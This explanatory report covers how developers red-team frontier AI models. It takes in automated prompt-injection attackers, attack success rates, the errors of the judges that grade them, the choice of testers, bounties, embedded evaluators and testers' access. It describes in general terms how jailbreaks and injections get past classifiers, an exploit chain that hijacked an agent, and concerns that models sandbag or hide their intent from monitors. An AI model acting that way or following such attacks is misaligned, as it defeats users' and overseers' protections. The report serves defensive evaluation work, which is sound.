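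OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The model's measured robustness varied greatly with the attacks tested. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. Wallace and colleagues also ranked GPT-Red's indirect attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They ran further tests on entire datasets and one domain, agentic coding, that they had excluded from training. Across these harder tests, the model failed on between 11% and just under 50% of attacks.

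GPT-Red's strength is prompt injection. It has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several turns, and on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. Its results therefore offer little reassurance about biological misuse, and OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 separately. Wallace and colleagues also caution that GPT-Red isn't always better than human testers, who may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it never tries. In the competition, people had already written the scenarios and goals, so GPT-Red only had to find a way to reach those goals.

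### Why fixed attack sets lose value

The simplest alternative to an attacker that adapts is a stored list of attacks that worked before. Such a list takes few resources to run and tests every model on the same attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test of this kind, using known injections against connectors, the links between a model and services such as email. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of these attacks, GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1%, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of them, to the precision reported. Yet GPT-Red found working attacks against GPT-5.5, so that model's perfect score on the old attacks was a poor guide to how it would handle new ones.

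Anthropic had the same problem with the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Gray Swan developed with UK AISI from the work of thousands of human red teamers. Claude models had scored close to the maximum for several releases, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish between them, and Anthropic retired it after Sonnet 5. Its replacement has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks from a newer competition, which Gray Swan, UK AISI, CAISI and several developers helped build. The new set of attacks is also fixed, so it will presumably stop distinguishing between models too.

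Fixed sets of attacks can also be unfair to the models the attacks were originally aimed at, as with the stored jailbreaks in the Astra card. For this reason, Anthropic warns that the new benchmark's results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were targets in the competition, are not directly comparable with those for the other models.

Anthropic prefers adaptive attackers, which change their attacks according to how the model responds, for roughly these reasons. It tests coding and computer use with Gray Swan's Shade, which combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight. For browser use, it built its own test from professional red teamers' attacks. The table gives results for the models with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards.

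| Setting | Attempts allowed | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.31% of attempts; 7 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts; 13 scenarios |
| Computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 2.25% of attempts; 4 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts; 1 scenario |
| Browser use | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 0.93% of attempts; 9 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts; 11 scenarios |

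Safeguards helped in most cases. Anthropic's probes, which inspect incoming material for hidden instructions, cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 in coding to 0.18% of attempts and the number of scenarios with a successful attack to 4. In the browser test, no attack on either model succeeded with the full safeguards on. Small differences are less informative. For Claude Mythos 5 in coding, the share of successful attempts fell slightly with the probes on, but the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 8 to 11. The increase is probably due to chance, since a filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack.

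A model can also resist attacks well in one setting and poorly in another, which an average over all settings would hide. Attacks on Mythos 5, again without safeguards, succeeded in only 0.45% of coding attempts but 29.7% of browser attempts.

"Adaptive" is a matter of degree in these tests. In the coding test, Shade had practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models before Anthropic used it on the new ones. Sonnet 4.6 was one of those earlier models, and 12.71% of attempts on it succeeded. That rate may be higher because Sonnet 4.6 is a weaker model, but an attacker trained on Opus 5 itself would probably also have succeeded more often than the 0.56% in the table. Anthropic points out that the test is also biased in the other direction, because real attackers seldom know the exact deployment they face and risk detection with each attempt. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

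### One attempt and many

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) points out that the rate from one session may not recur in the next. A larger source of confusion is that developers count successes in two ways, per attempt and per scenario. In the coding test, Opus 5 withstood more than 99% of attempts but failed at least once in a third of the scenarios.

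If every attempt had the same chance of success, p, and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. At Opus 5's coding rate of 0.56%, 200 attempts would give about a 67% chance of success per scenario, or about 27 of the 40 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in only 13, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of scenarios, and every attempt failed in the rest.

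This is even clearer in computer use. The success rate per attempt was almost the same as in coding, at 0.54%, and the formula predicts at least one successful attack in about nine of the 14 scenarios. In fact, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where an attacker had about a 7.5% chance per attempt. No attack succeeded in 200 attempts at any other scenario. Almost identical rates per attempt can therefore result from many small weaknesses, as in coding, or from a single larger one, as in computer use. The single weakness is probably easier to fix.

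The newer Gray Swan benchmark gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | about 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | about 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | about 38% |

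One attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Multiplying the single-attempt success rate by 15, or putting it through the formula, would overstate the risk for all three models, so a planner has to test repeated attempts to learn what a persistent attacker can do.

GPT-5.6 Sol was trained against GPT-Red, but on these human-written attacks it did hardly any better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which had a rate of 20.8% within 15 attempts. Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack from the 2025 competition. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and tested its models through public interfaces, whose safeguards it could not see. Even so, the most natural reading is that training against GPT-Red protected GPT-5.6 very well against GPT-Red and similar attacks, but much less against some later human attacks. If so, developers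 shouldn't rely on the same automated attacker both to train a model and to test it.

### From findings to repeatable tests

People find many of the attacks that later become automated tests. After a campaign, OpenAI reviews the quality of the examples and uses them to build evaluations that it can run on later models. This approach suits findings such as the harmless-sounding "visual synonyms" that got past DALL-E's defences. Once a person has noticed the trick, a model can write hundreds of similar prompts, and another model can check the images.

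A test can store either the exact prompts or the strategy behind them. For its GPT-5.6 jailbreak test, OpenAI took strategies from internal red-teaming exercises and let the attackers probe, adapt and escalate during a conversation. Tests like this should stay useful longer than a list of prompts, because a small change in the model's refusals won't defeat them, but they are harder to compare across releases. OpenAI describes the results of the GPT-5.6 test as "directional rather than definitive".

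A regression test checks only whether an old weakness has come back. Training a model for a new purpose can undo an earlier fix, and so can loosening a classifier that blocks too many legitimate users. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from its previous testing periods to make sure that its safeguards still covered them, and began new attacks with its latest internal attackers. Neither kind of testing replaces the other. A failed regression test is important, but a pass is expected and reveals little about attacks that nobody has tried.

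It can also be unclear what a good score on a developer's own test set means. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed to refuse 8.5%, about a fifth of Sol's 41%. If both models faced the same attacks under the same conditions, this is good evidence that Astra itself is better than Sol at refusing requests in that kind of attack.

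OpenAI chose the requests, and their difficulty determines the score as much as the model does, so the 91.5% figure isn't evidence that 91.5% of real attempts would fail. With easier attacks, both models might have scored above 95%. Like the jailbreak results in the Astra card, the figure covers only one layer of the safeguards. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so the figure is more informative alongside the rate at which Astra refuses legitimate security work. OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to obstruct such work more at launch than it ultimately intends.

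### When the judge is wrong

All of these rates depend on someone or something deciding which attacks succeeded. A judge can make a false positive, counting a failed attack as a success, or it can miss a real one. Suppose that r is the true success rate, m is the share of real successes that the judge misses, and f is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. Then

reported rate = r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f.

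The table applies this to 10,000 attacks and an invented judge that misses 10% of successes and wrongly counts 1% of failures.

| True rate | Real successes counted | Failures counted as successes | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 80 | 18.8% |
| 0.5% | 45 | about 100 | 1.4% |
| 0.05% | about 5 | about 100 | 1.0% |

When attacks often succeed, the judge's misses make the reported rate slightly too low, but when attacks rarely succeed, false positives make it too high. In the second row, over two-thirds of the reported successes are false positives. The model in the third row is ten times as robust as the one in the second, but its reported rate is only about a quarter lower. A tester who knows the judge's miss rate (m) and false positive rate (f) can calculate the true success rate, r = (reported rate − f) / (1 − m − f). At very low rates, though, a small error in estimating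 f makes the result useless.

Recent models have attack success rates low enough that a judge's errors could distort them substantially. Opus 5's 0.56% attack success rate in coding amounts to about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts. A judge that wrongly counted one in 200 failed attacks as a success would report about 40 successes even if all 8,000 attempts had failed. This is no reason to think that Anthropic's figure is wrong, but measuring rates this low reliably requires a judge that makes this error far less often than once in 200 failed attacks.

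Grading errors become a bigger problem when attacks are repeated. If its errors were independent, a grader with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly report at least one success in about 87% of scenarios after 200 failed attempts in each. OpenAI's jailbreak test for GPT-5.6 reports the model's worst case, so both the model and the grader have to withstand every attack. OpenAI expects the scores to vary more as the number of attempts rises.

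The judge's errors aren't random either, because an attacker that learns from the judge's scores also learns its mistakes. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often exploited ambiguous rules. In one case, an attacker made an innocent request whose answer broke no rule in any ordinary sense but set off the automatic check. That check was a simple program, so replacing an AI judge with code doesn't remove the problem. Code does work well where the goal is concrete, such as whether a file left the test environment. When OpenAI added GPT-Red's results to the GPT-5.6 card in August 2026, it used an updated version of these tests with less ambiguous grading.

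For jailbreaks, the judge also has to decide how harmful an answer is. Wallace and colleagues scored answers by how close they came to the most harmful answer possible. They excluded attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked for a translation or similar change, because the model's answer would have given the user nothing new. Human judging also gets harder as models become more expert, because fewer people know enough to tell whether an answer is dangerous or only sounds dangerous.

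People can check the automated judge's work. When Wallace and colleagues reran the human attacks from the 2025 competition on GPT-5.6, the judge marked one attack as successful. A person read it and found that it had failed, which brought the model's score to 100%. Checking one apparent success is easy, but if testers check only the successes, their corrections can only make the model look safer. To find successful attacks that the judge missed, they would also have to read a sample of the attacks it marked as failures.

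## Choosing the testers

Few people know enough to check an automated judge's verdicts in more than one or two subjects, so developers hire several kinds of tester for the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5. That averages roughly 12 hours each, too little time for most people to learn a new subject.

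### What each kind of tester can recognise

The table is only a rough guide, since a virologist may also be a good hacker and a specialist firm may employ both.

| Tester | Well placed to recognise | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Domain scientists | Whether technical advice would work | Attacks that depend on how models and filters work |
| Security professionals | Realistic attack plans; ways to steal data through a product | Scientific errors; ordinary users' problems |
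| Specialist firms | Weak points in the design of the safeguards | Harms outside their specialty |
| Government staff | Threats to national security | Everyday faults outside their remit |
| Crowdworkers | Plainly offensive or rule-breaking answers | Whether an expert-sounding answer is correct |
| Bounty participants | Unusual attacks that take many tries | Failures that earn no prize |

For GPT-5, OpenAI contracted 19 people with biology PhDs to attack the model through its API for ten days. They worked about 380 hours in total and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Most reports contained some forbidden content, but OpenAI thought only three contained anything specific enough to be practically useful for developing a biological weapon. Testers without biological training might not have been able to tell those three from the rest.

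A separate team of 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement tried to get GPT-5 and an older model, o3, to help them plan violent attacks. They talked to the two models side by side without knowing which was which, and rated GPT-5's responses safer about 65% of the time. Two other outside groups spent two weeks on prompt injection and reported 47 findings, ten of them notable.

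Specialist firms can often explain why an attack worked, which a list of successful prompts would not make clear. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours attacking a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks, and found three partial weaknesses. FAR.AI also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat the whole system.

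Participants on Gray Swan's public platform made 28,367 attempts to get biological weapons information from GPT-5. They submitted 277 good jailbreak reports, a success rate of about 1%. OpenAI sorted the reports into six kinds and reviewed ten examples of each. Its output monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 examples, and the other two were grading errors. Using a public crowd produced persistent and varied attempts, and written scoring guides made up for the biological knowledge that many participants presumably lacked.

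UK AISI did better, finding one attack on GPT-5 that got past every layer. But it had the inside access to OpenAI's safeguards described earlier, so this doesn't show that government staff are more skilled than the other testers. OpenAI began fixing the weakness, and argued that anyone developing such an attack in practice would have triggered many warnings and eventually been banned.

Testers with a broad brief can find problems that none of these groups was looking for. Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, assigned more than 70 of its own experts to GPT-5 and ran almost a million automated conversations across 18 kinds of harm. Microsoft rated the model highly on most of these harms but found that it could do better at noticing and responding to some users in mental distress.

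Experts in a field may not know how people will use an AI product in it. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it. One was an engineer on a therapy app whose company had brought in psychologists. The psychologists' standard questionnaires were sound, but users became confused or impatient when an AI administered them. Ordinary users may be the best testers for failures like this, but Ren and colleagues found that red teams rarely consult them.

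### The Red Teaming Network and what came after

In 2023 OpenAI put out an open call for a Red Teaming Network, a standing group of experts to replace one-off recruitment before each major release. The call named 26 fields, including chemistry, cybersecurity, child safety, anthropology and finance. Applicants didn't need experience with AI. OpenAI looked for people from different backgrounds and parts of the world who had expertise in a relevant field, spoke more than one language fluently and had no conflicts of interest. It paid members for the projects they joined, which usually required non-disclosure agreements, and told them that as little as five hours a year would be useful.

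A network this broad helps a developer that doesn't know where its next model will fail, but OpenAI limited this advantage by choosing members for each project according to fit.

By 2025 the network was one of several sources of testers. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used 16 network members with PhDs relevant to biosafety, who had all joined its earlier biosafety exercises. It also used specialist firms, government institutes and contractors whom a vendor recruited as novices. A month later, it added the crowd of testers on Gray Swan's platform for GPT-5. OpenAI also consults a network of physicians and an expert council on well-being. Firms and purpose-built panels seem to have supplemented the network more than replaced it.

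### Expert probing

In the expert probing described earlier, specialists try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the model. The experts tried tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory protocols and using biological design software, then filled in a survey on how well the model did and how much it would help people of different skill levels.

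The experts rated the model's success at about 7.7 on a scale of one to ten. It came close to a specialist on knowledge questions but was less reliable at carrying out tasks. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, because they already have laboratory experience and judgement. An undergraduate would still need practical skills, and some of the model's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. The experts worried most about a resourceful, persistent novice.

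The panel had only seven people, and their average score depends on which tasks they chose to try. Their written judgements are more useful than the score, because someone who has done the work can tell that a wrong detail would ruin months of effort, even if it would lose only one point on a benchmark.

OpenAI also tested novices. Contractors with science or engineering backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on producing dangerous biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources. On the toxin quiz, the average score was 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. On the bacterium quiz, it was 36.9% with and 37.8% without. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect and didn't find one, but a modest benefit remains possible, especially for the toxin.

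These results don't contradict the experts' estimates. The experts used a model without refusals to estimate what it could contribute if the safeguards failed, while the quizzes measured what a novice could get in an hour from a version of the product with working safeguards.

OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had run the same kind of panel for GPT-5 and shared the exercise in both system cards, but the GPT-5 card gives neither a panel size nor scores. The closest equivalent in that card is manual testing by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which found the helpful-only GPT-5 broadly similar in capability to the helpful-only o3.

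### Bounties and competitions

Bounties pay for successful attacks, whatever the attacker's qualifications. Before releasing Sonnet 5, Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a week-long bounty with a prize pool for successful prompt injections. Expert red teamers attacked several companies' models in 11 new scenarios across coding, computer use and other tools. The organisers hid the models' identities so that nobody could target a particular company's model. Each person could submit at most one successful attack per scenario per model, which stopped anyone from collecting prizes by repeating a single trick.

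| Model | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.08% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.66% |

The worst result for any model was 14.29%. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 tied overall but had different weaknesses. In coding, 0.1% of attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 and 0.41% succeeded against Opus 4.8. In general tool use, Sonnet 5 failed 0.35% of the time, while Opus 4.8 had no failures.

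Anthropic tested its own models without the extra protections in its products, but tested its rivals' models as customers get them, possibly with safeguards. That should have favoured the rivals, so the gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 is probably real for these scenarios. It is harder to judge how safe 0.19% is, because the card doesn't disclose the number of participants or the prize money, and a large prize would presumably have attracted more skilled attackers.

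OpenAI's bounty for ChatGPT agent had a narrower target and was more selective about who could take part. Researchers needed an invitation or a successful application, although OpenAI called the programme public. Only a universal jailbreak counted, meaning a single strategy that got through a "ladder" of several biological steps. The bounty began when the product was released, so it could not inform the release decision, but it could still catch attacks that earlier testers had missed.

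Prizes also affect what people report. The 16 network members who tested ChatGPT agent submitted 110 sets of conversations they considered unsafe. They flagged another 69 that they thought were safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the model was needlessly cautious. A bounty hunter has no financial reason to report a needless refusal or an odd behaviour that fits no prize category. Bounties therefore work best once a developer knows which failure it wants to rule out.

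### Returning testers and new ones

Testers who return for several models already know the safeguards and don't have to rediscover old attacks. UK AISI's work on ChatGPT agent began with o3 and an earlier set of defences. Over four rounds of attacks and fixes, its team found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. A new team brought in to test the finished agent would have had little time for four rounds.

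Familiarity can also make testers predictable. One researcher told Ren and colleagues that red teamers who know how a model was trained look for bugs along those lines and so fall into the "defense trap". The interviews also suggest that forcing testers to be original can backfire. A manager told one outside expert to ignore any strategy already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed the weakness it exploited. They may well have done so, but an old weakness can return when a model changes, and nobody would notice if every tester avoided the documented strategies.

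OpenAI's biology team for GPT-5 had 19 testers. About half had substantial experience of attacking OpenAI's earlier models, and OpenAI chose the other half for their backgrounds in computational biology. It published only the combined results, so we don't know which half found the three serious jailbreaks. Separate results for each half would still have been hard to interpret, because the groups differed in expertise as well as experience and shared their discoveries in a common chat channel. Until someone publishes a clearer comparison, using both kinds of tester seems sensible.

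### How employers and budgets shape the work

A tester who finds a serious flaw late in development may delay a launch, and employers don't always welcome that. In the organisations that Ren and colleagues studied, red teaming usually began after the software was complete, and sometimes just before release. One interviewee's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the attackers should let the defenders win. Another interviewee's team broke into the system behind a weather app and found that they could pause the sensors. The defenders had no way to fix this, and managers angrily ordered the team to stop.

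Staffing was uneven too. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and one red team consisted of four part-time interns. Interviewees thought companies with more money and computing power could take security more seriously, while those trying to catch up focused on avoiding mistakes and keeping their users.

Regulation can also narrow the work. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the bot produce them. An engineer at an online shop said the company aimed to be second-worst on AI safety, because that would be enough to avoid regulators' attention.

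Employers also influence who stays in the job. Most interviewees worked at companies that offered no formal psychological support to people who spent their days with disturbing content. At one company, men who disliked reviewing AI-generated pornography left or moved to other work, and managers gave the task to women. Anthropic says that its contracts with data-work platforms include wellness standards for crowdworkers.

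Ren and colleagues recruited their interviewees through social networks and personal referrals. More than half had less than a year's experience, and many tested consumer applications or worked in universities. The study therefore can't show that OpenAI or Anthropic puts similar pressure on its staff. But any company with a launch date has a reason to dislike late findings, and its employees risk more than outside testers do by insisting on them.

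### Payment, secrecy and the right to publish

Outside testers also have ties to the developer. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline on principle. It argues that the field needs stable funding, and says that payment never depends on the result. Paying regardless of the result rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but a firm that hopes for another contract may still be reluctant to embarrass its client.

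Assessors also sign non-disclosure agreements. The excerpts that OpenAI has published let assessors use their work for non-commercial research, subject to the written approval mentioned earlier. The agreement's terms are confidential, as is anything found with an unreleased model. One excerpt lifts the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. It also exempts research results that come from a publicly available version of the technology.

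These terms restrict findings much more when OpenAI fixes the problem before release. Such findings show how the model changed, but the only evidence for them comes from a version the public never had, so the tester needs permission to describe them. If a jailbreak still works after release, the tester may be able to reproduce it on the public model and write about it.

OpenAI says it reviews testers' publications to protect confidential information and check facts. Both reasons are reasonable, since testers sometimes see details that would help an attacker or a competitor. OpenAI also points to reports that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after its review. Those reports show that OpenAI approves some publications, but outsiders can't tell what it refused or what testers never submitted.

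Critics of outside testing mostly object to the developer's control over the arrangement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* argues that evaluators must be free to explain what they couldn't check. That would be difficult under a contract whose terms are secret. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thinks evaluators need a viable business model and asks who will pay for it (CNBC, republished as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

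### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Part of the case for this is that evaluators inside a company can test models before they are finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in the outcome, since it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

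METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had faced the same problem with GPT-5. It had three weeks to judge whether the model could sabotage research or escape human control, and concluded that this was unlikely. It noted that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because OpenAI could have been using the model internally. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI, for example that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning, whereas someone inside the company could look for evidence of that.

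Anthropic was the first to give outside evaluators employee-like access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun doing so with a team from METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They don't see customer data or privileged legal correspondence, and Anthropic withholds the models' architecture unless it approves an exception.

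METR can publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object if it thinks the redactions are excessive. These rights are much stronger than those in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, which allow publication only with the company's consent.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting company, is more questionable. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too large to depend on one client, but Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will fund its evaluation work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators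 shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess, as Accenture does with Anthropic. SecureBio is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator.

OpenAI's start was more troubled. In October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. On 16 November the company signed its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He hopes it is a pilot for something closer to that pledge.

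The White House accord of 29 September sets a weaker standard. It is voluntary and encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which could mean anything from an arrangement like METR's, with desks at Anthropic, to a much more limited review. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, and takes OpenAI's silence about Altman's earlier promise as a sign that the company is retreating from that promise. The steps at Anthropic and OpenAI don't settle what kind of auditor the other signatories will choose.

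By early December 2026, METR's team had been inside Anthropic for less than two months and OpenAI's agreements were a few weeks old. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such schemes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Anthropic's terms provide much of the access evaluators need. It is harder to judge how much influence their findings will have until an evaluator reports a serious problem shortly before a launch.

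## Choosing how much access testers get

METR's team at Anthropic has roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, but most outside testers get much less. Some test the product as customers will use it. Others get a version with some safeguards removed, or information about how the safeguards work. By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors models that are public or nearly ready for release, but it offers deeper access under strict security measures when a test requires it.

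How much access testers need depends on what the developer wants to know. If a virologist asks the finished product about a dangerous pathogen and it refuses, she learns something about the safeguards but not whether the model could have answered. She can test that with a helpful-only model, a version that hasn't been trained to refuse, though this won't show whether a member of the public could get the same answer from the product.

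### What each kind of access can show

The table below lists kinds of access, roughly from least to most revealing. A snapshot is a copy of the model from some point during training, and fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and activations are the values the model computes while processing an input. Testers can combine kinds of access, for example by reading the chain of thought of a helpful-only model.

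| Access | Question it can answer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Released product | Can people get harmful help from the system as it is? | Users are already exposed |
| Early snapshot | What is the model beginning to be able to do? | Later training can make the results obsolete |
| Filters off | Does the model itself refuse? | No evidence about the filters |
| Helpful-only model | What could the model contribute if its safeguards failed? | No evidence about the safeguards; serious if it leaks |
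| Visible chain of thought | Did the model underperform on purpose or plan to deceive? | The written reasoning may be incomplete |
| Grey-box access | Where are the safeguards weakest? | Real attackers lack this information |
| Fine-tuning | What could someone train the model to do? | Takes skill and computing power |
| Weights and activations | What happens inside the model? | Hard for a developer to share securely |

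Ahmad and colleagues write that testing an early model without safeguards can guide the first rounds of post-training, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant. But an early model is harder to work with and usually less helpful, so testers may underestimate what later versions will be able to do. The developer may also need to do extra engineering to give testers access to it.

Once post-training is under way, testers can examine refusals and any abilities the training has added. They can also attack classifiers and other outer layers once the developer has built them, though account bans and the staff who respond to misuse may not be in place yet. Only the released system has all of its protections and its links to outside tools, but by then users have already been exposed to any weakness the testers find.

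Early tests can miss an ability that appears later, or find a problem that the next round of training would have removed. For both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints as well as the final candidates, so they could check which findings still held. The assessors finished testing each model after OpenAI had already deployed it broadly inside the company, which is the timing problem METR had raised about GPT-5.

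OpenAI let several organisations read GPT-5's chain of thought. Without it, they might not have been able to tell whether the model had failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The chain of thought helps with this only if the model writes down its real reasons, so METR also needed OpenAI's assurances about the model's training.

Testers who reach the model through an API can send thousands of automated prompts, while those who use the consumer product see more clearly what an ordinary user would experience.

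Deeper access creates risks for the developer. A criminal who obtained a helpful-only model would have no refusals to get around. Ahmad and colleagues also worry about "picking early winners", since testers with their own research or businesses gain a head start from seeing a model early. These risks are reasons to choose testers carefully and protect the model, but the finished product is still a poor substitute for a helpful-only model when testing what the model can do.

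### More access than an attacker would have

Testers usually have a few weeks to look for vulnerabilities, while attackers have as long as the model remains available. Giving testers advantages that attackers lack, such as seeing a classifier's scores or having OpenAI switch off its ban system, helps them find in those weeks some of what attackers might find in a year.

In September 2025, UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of work in which the institute had this kind of access. UK AISI's brief account, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, credits "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and refers readers to the two companies for the rest. Most of the evidence about what the access achieved therefore comes from the companies whose products UK AISI was testing.

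Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its constitutional classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave the two institutes:

- prototypes of the classifiers before they went live
- versions of the system ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected
- the classifiers' scores as the testers worked
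- documents on the design of the safeguards, their known weaknesses and the requests they should block.

The range of versions let testers develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it as Anthropic added defences. If they had started with the full system, they often could not have told whether a failed attack had nearly worked. The classifier scores also showed whether a change brought an attack closer to success, while a block alone would have shown only that it failed. Helpful-only versions gave testers a standard for judging how harmful a jailbroken answer was.

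The government testers found several universal jailbreaks. One of them led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a patch for that attack would not have stopped related ones. Anthropic also says repeated testing was more useful than single evaluations. Its staff were in daily contact with the testers at critical times.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI ran from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute its internal policy on biological misuse, along with the prototypes and access to its monitors' reasoning described earlier. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations of the system to follow up on particular results. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and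 others led it to change enforcement or train the classifiers further.

Some of the weaknesses were in how OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful material enter or leave in certain places without passing through moderation. A team with access to only the model or only the classifier couldn't have found these gaps, so testers with deep access to the components still needed to test the whole product.

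CAISI's work on ChatGPT agent shows how early access can also help with a later test of the released product. CAISI first used the agent before release to understand how OpenAI had built it. After the release, it found two new security flaws that it at first thought nobody could exploit. It then combined them with an attack on the AI itself, and the combination worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. Because the attack worked on the released product, there was no need to check whether it would carry over from a test version. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

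That question does arise for much of UK AISI's work, because OpenAI had turned off its ban system for the tests. Towards the end, the institute could find universal attacks on the full moderation system only with sophisticated techniques. OpenAI argues that warnings and bans would stop a real attacker before they found one. That seems right for someone who uses a single account, but it is less certain for an attacker who spreads the work over many accounts, unless OpenAI can link them.

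The testers' level of access affects what planners can conclude from a success or a failure. If skilled testers with inside information fail to break a safeguard, attackers without that information will probably find it hard too. If the testers succeed, planners still have to find out whether the attack works with every protection on and how much suspicion it attracts. When testers have restricted access, a success is immediately worrying, but a failure may only mean they ran out of time.

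The same reasoning applies to capability tests with a helpful-only model. If experts can't get dangerous help even from a model that doesn't refuse, the safeguards matter less. This reasoning doesn't apply to an early snapshot, which may fail only because it lacks post-training.

Neither company compared these testers with an equally skilled team that lacked the inside information, so the accounts don't show how much of the success came from access and how much from expertise or the length of the collaboration. Both companies also had a reason to present the work as a success. Still, a team without the scores and documents seems unlikely to have been faster. Testers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 again had grey-box access.

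### What developers report

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers for the highest level of access they had given any outside evaluator before releasing their leading model. The survey had five levels:

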